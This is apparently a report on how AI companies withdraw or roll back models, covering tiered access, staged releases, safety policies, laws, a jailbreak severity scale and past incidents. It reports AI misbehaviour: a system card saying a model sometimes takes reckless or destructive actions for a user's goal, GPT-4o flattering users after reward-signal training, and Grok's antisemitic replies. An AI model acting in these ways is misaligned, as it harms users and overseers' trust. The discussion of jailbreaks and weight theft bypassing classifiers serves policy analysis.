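The episode also shows why a company should announce a partial withdrawal. Developers who know that Fable 5 has declined a task can give the task to another model, but if they receive a weakened answer without knowing it, they may spend days looking for a bug in their own code.

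### Where the separation holds and where it fails

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers could still use Opus 4.8, so a company that had prepared to switch could keep its product running, as long as Opus 4.8 had capacity for the extra traffic. Mythos 5, the vetted tier, could also return before Fable 5, the public one, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that it did, to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could approve a list of 100 organizations, which it could not do for everyone with a Claude account.

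The two models had the same weights, so they also had the same faults. According to the system card, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic expected Fable 5 to behave similarly. Classifiers that detect hacking and dangerous biology would not necessarily stop an agent from deleting the wrong files. If Anthropic found a fault of this kind that was serious enough to require withdrawal, it would have to withdraw both tiers.

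Stealing the model's weights would also defeat the separation, because the classifiers are not part of the weights and a thief could run the model without them. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were prioritizing this.

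Other products can also depend on a tier. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5.2, it would have to move Claude Security to another model or suspend it.

A legal order might also not match the boundaries that a company has built. The June order named two models and barred a class of people from using them. Even if Anthropic had blocked every cybersecurity request to Fable 5, it would still have broken the order by letting a French user translate a letter with the model. Anthropic could have complied by sending only foreign users to Opus 4.8, but it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

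Separate weights don't solve this problem. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, OpenAI held back all three versions, including Luna, its fast, low-cost version. An order that barred unvetted users from developing attacks on software would have been much easier for Anthropic to follow, since Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to prevent that.

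### Releasing a model in stages

A company can reduce the need for a recall by giving a new model to a few customers first. The US government asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its launch, the first time it had asked this of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

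The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after its preview began.

If the tests had found a serious problem during those 13 days, OpenAI would have had to cut off about 20 customers, because no one else had used the model yet. Fable 5's users, by contrast, went almost three weeks without a model that some of them had already built into their software.

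A staged release may leave some jailbreaks undiscovered until the general release, because a small group of trusted partners won't try everything that the public will. It also gives whoever approves the customers a great deal of power. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become normal. Its own safety rules did not require the delay. Sol had not crossed OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold, and in tests on Firefox and Chrome it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026).

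In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a model before release requires no kill switch or help from cloud partners, and customers don't have to rewrite any software. But it works only for problems the company finds before release, and the company loses the sales.

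Anthropic has made staged access a standing arrangement. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it made Fable available to all users and invited cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Cybersecurity applicants go through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers through a similar program for the life sciences.

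Approved users also accept monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos 5.2 for 30 days to check for misuse, including attacks spread over many separate requests. It is introducing a system that runs these checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have an agreement that Anthropic will not retain their data can keep that agreement.

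### Does vetting favor large firms?

Large firms have lawyers and security departments to handle an application, and often have an existing relationship with the AI company. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI did not disclose which companies were in the GPT-5.6 preview.

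Some of the current rules are also easier for large organizations to meet. Only organizations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). By December 15, 2026, users with Defense Access must switch to a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. A bank can assign staff to make that change, but a researcher working alone may have to rebuild their own tools.

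Goldman reported a related concern about Fable 5's hidden limits from Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI. Howard argued that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

The main reply is that early access for large firms can protect many people who never use the model. When a cloud company fixes a flaw in its systems, all its customers benefit. Smaller defenders also have some access of their own, since individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models.

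This reply is more convincing for defensive work than for independent security research. A free scan gives a project a list of possible flaws, but the project's volunteers can't direct the model to investigate anything else. Freelance penetration testers are worse off. They can't apply for Red Team Access by themselves, and Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

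## What company safety plans and laws say about withdrawal

A company that can switch off a model still has to decide, preferably before an emergency, when it would do so. Company safety plans and a few laws settle part of that question.

### A plan from 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first full treatment of the problem. It draws on how computer security teams handle break-ins and covers only hosted models, not open-weight ones.

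They described five types of response. A company can block particular users or allow only approved ones. It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can remove features or filter dangerous answers, as Fable 5's classifiers do. It can forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure could hurt people. It can also shut the model down, which might mean taking it off the market, destroying it or cutting power to its machines.

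A company can combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the company might keep the model running for customers whose work affects people's safety and move everyone else to an older model.

A company does most of the work before anything goes wrong. It lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, decides what evidence would trigger a response, and names the people who can order one. It arranges backup systems with safety-critical customers. Its contracts give it the right to restrict the model and exempt those restrictions from any uptime guarantee, so that refund costs don't pressure it to restore a dangerous model. Staff then train on the most likely and most severe scenarios.

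In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, about 15% of a model's answers between 1 and 2 a.m. have nothing to do with the questions, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. Only a tenth of those answers go to a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, so bad ratings reach the automatic limit of 3% only when about 30% of answers are irrelevant. The system then cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without further authorization.

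Detection and diagnosis take about four hours in this case. Getting permission takes no time, because the plan has already given it.

O'Brien and colleagues still expected companies to hesitate to shut down a model. A shutdown can break customers' software, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. The company loses money and reputation, and may face legal claims and lose customers to a less careful competitor. False alarms also make staff slower to treat an alert as an emergency. As a partial remedy, they proposed a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown. They also worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products depended on them.

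That dependence has grown since 2023, and so has the amount of written policy. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), added that companies need continuous logging and preset thresholds to make such corrections work. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It was unclear how they were using the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Chinese rules require developers to assess models before release and to report incidents, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) found that preparation for emergencies remained underdeveloped.

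### What three companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts gave these frameworks the three highest grades among nine companies, but the best was a B-. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, stopped collecting evidence on June 3, nine days before the US order.

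The usual trigger for withdrawing a model is a dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes a commitment to stop deploying a model if such a capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. This commitment works best for a model that is still in testing. Once a model is in service, the reason to withdraw it may be a new jailbreak, stolen weights or a government order, and the model itself may not have changed.

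Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic would also withdraw a model already in service and replace it with a less capable one if even temporary safeguards were inadequate.

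Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some companies now make them conditional on what competitors do. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. But the condition is hard to apply in an emergency, when nobody has time to find out what competitors intend.

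Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organized around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. No heading in its table of contents refers to withdrawing a model.

OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews severe risks, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. These arrangements suit decisions that a company can discuss for a week, but for an urgent withdrawal at night, it matters more whether the person on duty may act alone.

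Anthropic has made one promise about speed. If it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. The promise doesn't mention withdrawing the model, and confirming the jailbreak could be the slowest step. Anthropic is also creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

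OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework has a section on detecting, investigating, mitigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, set no deadline for withdrawing a model.

OpenAI promised regular safety drills when it introduced its first framework in December 2023. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised exercises for several kinds of incident, including a jailbreak so severe that the company would have to restrict access. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework made no such promise. Publishing how long a practice withdrawal took, both on a company's own service and on each cloud partner's, would be much better evidence than a promise to practice.

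### What the law can require

None of the rules in this table gives a company a fixed number of hours to withdraw a model.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of a company | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Be able to shut a covered model down completely | "Promptly" |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model at the European Commission's request | No fixed period |
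| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable | No fixed period |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, came closest to requiring a kill switch. Before training one of the very large models it covered, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies outside its control, such as downloaded weights. The developer would also have had to describe when it would carry out a shutdown and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical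 infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, has no shutdown requirement.

The European Commission has the broadest power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall includes disabling a system that customers already have. Cutting off existing users is therefore closer to a recall.

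The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may offer binding commitments instead. The ordinary procedure takes weeks, because the EU's product rules, which the Act applies to these cases, normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before the authorities act. The authorities can skip that step if the matter is urgent, so the Commission could move quickly.

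Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter commits them to keep a model's risks acceptable, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. But each company defines acceptable risk in its own framework, so the code depends on the same documents that the expert panel graded.

The code also sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days to send a first report about serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. METR (2025) included similar deadlines in a template that companies can adapt for their own frameworks.

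A reporting deadline doesn't require a company to withdraw a model. A company in California could discover a critical safety incident, keep the model running for two weeks and still report on time, unless people were in imminent danger. Reports are still useful, because a regulator can't ask for a withdrawal if it doesn't know about the problem. New York's 72-hour deadline would alert officials 12 days sooner than California's usual one. But if a problem required action the same afternoon, officials would need other powers or the company's cooperation. The US order of June 2026, which took effect immediately, relied on export controls.

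### Scoring a jailbreak

Much of this depends on how serious a problem is, and companies and governments have had no common way to measure the severity of jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

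Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** How many different targets or types of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

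Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model discover a serious flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use and write a working attack. Only a few experts in the world could have done the same, so capability gain gets the top score of 4. The prompt works on the first try, so ease of weaponization is also high. But it works only on this flaw, so breadth is 0. The researcher spent months finding the prompt and has told only the developer, so discoverability is also 0.

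Two high scores and two zeros give a middling total, which sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. The listed reasons for raising it include a new, hard-to-find, critical flaw in widely used software, so they would probably raise it here.

A week later, someone posts the prompt on a public forum. Discoverability goes from 0 to the maximum, and the total score rises even though the model hasn't changed. Six months later, free scanning tools can find the same flaw and produce the same attack. The capability gain is now 0, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

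Some hospitals may still not have fixed their software by then, but withdrawing the model would no longer protect them, because attackers could use the scanners instead. The scale measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options.

### Who should set the bar?

Developers who use this scale would be grading flaws in their own products, and a high grade could reduce their sales. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complained that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

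The rule against lowering a score gives some protection, but not if the developer scores the capability gain as 0 at the start, because the scoring then stops. The bypass behind the June order shows how much can depend on that first score. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests a capability gain at or near zero, but the US government had considered the bypass serious enough to restrict access to two models.

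Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools can also hide a large increase in what attackers as a group can do when every company's models are improving. Each new release makes more capabilities widely available, so the same jailbreak scores lower on the next model, and no single company's model may ever seem to add much. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would reveal the increase, but it would be a poor guide to whether withdrawing one model would help.

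The draft also doesn't link any level to withdrawal. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that is already causing devastation, and a company that waited for that before suspending a model would be acting too late.

The government could set the standard instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would grade models, so officials would still need a way to judge individual jailbreaks. The industry is moving faster. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by early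 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A scale for rating jailbreaks is better than none, even if developers write it. Without one, a developer has no agreed way to decide which report to handle first, and a government has no agreed point at which to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* identifies the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software security has relied on for years, as the model for Anthropic's proposal. Anyone can use that system's published rules to check and challenge a software company's score. If jailbreaks had a similar scale, an official who disagreed with a developer's score could ask to see the tests behind it. That disagreement would be easier to settle than one about whether a model is "dangerous".

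The threshold for withdrawal is a separate decision, which developers can share with others. A developer and an outside tester could each score every serious report, and the developer could commit in advance to suspending the model if either score reaches an agreed level.

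## Earlier rollbacks and withdrawals, from Tay to Grok

Companies have withdrawn or rolled back AI products many times over the past decade. Most details of these cases come from the company at fault, which knows the most about what happened but has a reputation to protect. The reports also over-represent failures that the public could see, because companies seldom publish accounts of faults they fix before users notice.

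### Products that lasted days

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. In less than 24 hours, users had baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down and apologized, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Nobody had time to build anything on Tay, so removing it disrupted very little.

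In November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta took it down about three days later, after scientists found that it produced convincing articles full of invented facts. The weights stayed available to researchers, so the model remained in use.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after adding image generation. Users had posted historically inaccurate results, such as racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Gemini could still answer questions and generate other images, and Google didn't start allowing pictures of people again until that August.

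Companies still pull AI features within days of releasing them. Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that, in the summer of 2026, an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a Meta photo tool on Instagram lasted a week.

In 2024, Google was able to turn off Gemini's generation of images of people while keeping the rest of Gemini running. A fault in how a model generally behaves affects every conversation, so the company has to change or replace the model.

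### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday, April 24, and everyone had the update by Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two published accounts, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because some users were asking ChatGPT for mental health advice.

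The problem came from how OpenAI trains updates. The model writes answers to sample questions, and several scoring systems, called reward signals, rate them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

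OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. It tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company did not require updates to pass a test for it.

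OpenAI therefore chose to trust good test results over a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. It measured whether users liked the answers, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training would make the model flatter users more, and that would raise its test scores. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

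OpenAI spent the two days after the release monitoring how people used the model and reading their feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

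It made sense to use both a new system prompt and a rollback. The prompt was faster and could discourage flattery, but it couldn't undo the training that had made flattery more likely. The rollback removed the faulty version altogether about a day later.

OpenAI might have been able to replace the model in less than the 24 hours it took. The company said it went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems, which was reasonable because the new system prompt was already in place. If the model had been helping people attack hospitals, OpenAI could have accepted more errors to move faster, or refused requests for the model until the old version was ready.

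OpenAI then changed its testing:

- Problems with a model's behavior, such as unreliability or a tendency to make things up, can now block a release even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the release process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

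These changes should prevent some rollbacks, but none of them would make a rollback faster. OpenAI also didn't promise to detect bad updates sooner after releasing them.

### Faults that got a sentence or two

OpenAI's release notes also mention smaller faults that the company never publicly explained at length. On June 6, 2025, it said it was rolling back a less than week-old version of another model, o4-mini. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, which mark possibly unacceptable material. The monitoring caught this problem probably because flags are easy to count, whereas OpenAI had no comparable count of flattering answers in April.

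Another fault lasted much longer, for 25 days. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that its GPT-5.2 model spends reasoning before it answers on the Standard and Light settings. It accidentally reduced the time on the Extended setting too, and didn't restore it until February 4. A model that reasons for less time still gives plausible answers, so nobody can identify the fault from one screenshot.

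Faults can be harder to find in cases like these than in the better-known ones. Thousands of users will test an offensive chatbot and post its worst answers within minutes, but a company won't have that help in finding a subtle fault or a jailbreak that its users are keeping secret.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply. On July 8, 2025, those replies included praise for Hitler and antisemitic stereotypes, and the bot called itself "MechaHitler" while neo-Nazi accounts encouraged it.

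According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to software that feeds the bot accidentally added instructions that the company had stopped using. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and blamed three. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

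The second and third instructions would do little harm in a thread about football, but in a thread full of hate speech they led the bot to match the existing posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, a little over 16 hours after the update. Its other services that used Grok models kept running. The time roughly matches NPR's observations. The bot had apparently stopped giving text replies by that afternoon, though it kept posting images for a while before those stopped too.

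The company apparently turned the bot off before it had found the cause. It could have done so several hours earlier, because it didn't need to know which sentence in the prompt was at fault to see that the bot was praising Hitler. Looking for the cause first may have seemed reasonable while staff hoped to fix the bot quickly and keep it online.

Disabling the bot didn't remove what it had already posted. Grok's official account said xAI was working to take down the inappropriate posts, and many disappeared. Most AI models answer in private, so a company that withdraws one usually has no comparable way to retrieve its answers.

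To fix the bot, xAI deleted the old instructions and tested the system on simulated versions of the posts and threads that had triggered the behavior. It also added monitoring and new checks before release, and said it would publish the bot's new system prompt. The company apologized late on Friday, July 11, and the bot had resumed posting by the time Engadget published *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

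NPR traced the problem to an earlier change, made over the preceding weekend, when xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The company removed that instruction on Tuesday. If the instruction was the main cause, the fault was live for about two days. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted.

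Both sets of instructions could have contributed. Only xAI has the records that would settle the question, and an accidental update is less embarrassing for the company than a deliberate instruction. The time the bot stopped is more reliable than the time the fault began, because outsiders could see the bot stop.

It was also the second time in three months that xAI had blamed a Grok scandal on a change to the bot's instructions. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Developers can change a model's instructions quickly, which is useful in an emergency but also makes it easy to break the product overnight.

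### Gemma in Google's AI Studio

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for software developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had fabricated criminal allegations against her and supported them with links to fake news articles, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). She had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about Gemma's false claims.

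Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday, October 31, and late that day Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, found Google vague about its reasons but thought the letter was the likely cause. According to VentureBeat, Google said it wanted "to prevent confusion" and that AI Studio was a tool for developers, who have to attest that they are developers before they use it.

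Google may have had earlier warnings. According to Briefly's *Defamation flap sees Google yank Gemma from AI Studio*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued the company over false statements by its models, and his lawsuit dated Gemma's false statements to August. If that date is right, Gemma was generating false accusations about real people for at least two months before Google acted.

After the removal, developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running them. The same question could therefore still produce the same false accusation. Google had removed the easiest way for a member of the public to ask Gemma that question and take the answer as Google's. That may have been all it wanted, since models of this kind often invent facts and a developer testing one is more likely than the public to know this.

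### Losing GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without a notice period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The old models remained available through the API.

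OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o went smoothly on a technical level. Users kept their conversations and had a newer model that OpenAI considered better, but many were furious. Some had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had come to rely on it for company or emotional support.

OpenAI reversed course in about a day. Around noon Pacific time on August 8, Sam Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to August 10, but Willison had posted it on August 8, minutes after Altman wrote it. At first, users had to turn on GPT-4o in their settings. On August 12, it returned to the standard menu for all paying users, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat.

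Altman called the sudden removal of models that people depended on in their work "a mistake". Platformer argued that AI companies should give users at least several months to move to another model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. In such an emergency, a withdrawal would cause all the problems of the August 2025 removals, and the company couldn't avoid them by planning a longer transition.

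The case is harder when the model may be harming some of the people who want to keep it. A few days before the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison relayed an argument from a TikTok by Casey Fiesler, a professor, that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for life advice, but that those same people could suffer most if their model changed without warning.

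In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how this became another grievance among GPT-4o's supporters. In effect, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the conversations that most worried the company while keeping it available for others, much as Anthropic later used classifiers to keep Fable 5 from handling requests about hacking.

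On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, set for February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), and the company had tried to make its newer models warmer and better at creative work. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would still be 700,000 people.

Business customers could still use GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API also kept a version of GPT-4o. On February 17, according to Wu, OpenAI removed from the API the version that ChatGPT users had known, and the newest one left dated from November 2024. Two models with the same name can behave quite differently, so anyone who relies on the API as a backup needs to check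 which version it offers.

OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90.

### What users said about it

Researchers have studied the protest mostly through posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them and sorted them by subject. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user wrote that being unable to use GPT-4o "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". Another regretted not getting a chance to say goodbye.

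Lai also found that people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to talk about their rights. A phrase search found language about rights in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those posts. People who mentioned a loss of choice wrote about grief or friendship roughly as often as those who didn't.

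This suggests that users objected to how OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. The study can't show that a gentler removal would have prevented the protest, because everyone in it experienced the same abrupt one. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate when they post publicly.

Wu's much larger sample contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had written. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model and 28% said no other model was an adequate replacement. Only 2.3% of all posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

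Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, at a higher level than in August, despite two weeks' notice. This doesn't show that notice is useless, because by then the hashtag had an established following, and this time the removal was permanent.

Both studies chose their posts by a protest hashtag, which excludes everyone who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study posted an average of about 10 times each. The studies are a good source on why people objected, but they are poor evidence of how many did.

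Attachment can be even stronger in apps designed for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares the reaction to GPT-5 with Reddit posts about Replika, a companion app that removed a feature for erotic roleplay. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and wrote more often of having lost their companion's personality completely. In a second study, Replika users expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

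Users have reacted this way across companies and languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" over the loss of GPT-4o. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 in San Francisco on August 2, 2025, according to Platformer, even though Anthropic had announced the model's retirement about two months before cutting off access.

A company that withdraws a popular model in an emergency should therefore expect immediate pressure to restore it. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o after a day because it had removed the model to simplify its product. If it had removed the model because of a danger it couldn't describe in public, it would have faced the same anger without being able to explain the decision or reverse it.

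### How long each case took

The table divides each case into detection, decision and execution, where execution covers everything after the decision. For GPT-4o in August 2025, the problem was the removal itself, so the times run from the removal to the model's return.

| Case | Total time | What is known about the stages | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | About a day | No breakdown | Unclear |
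| Galactica demonstration, 2022 | About 3 days | No breakdown | Unclear |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | About 3 weeks | Google acted within days of widespread criticism | Detection |
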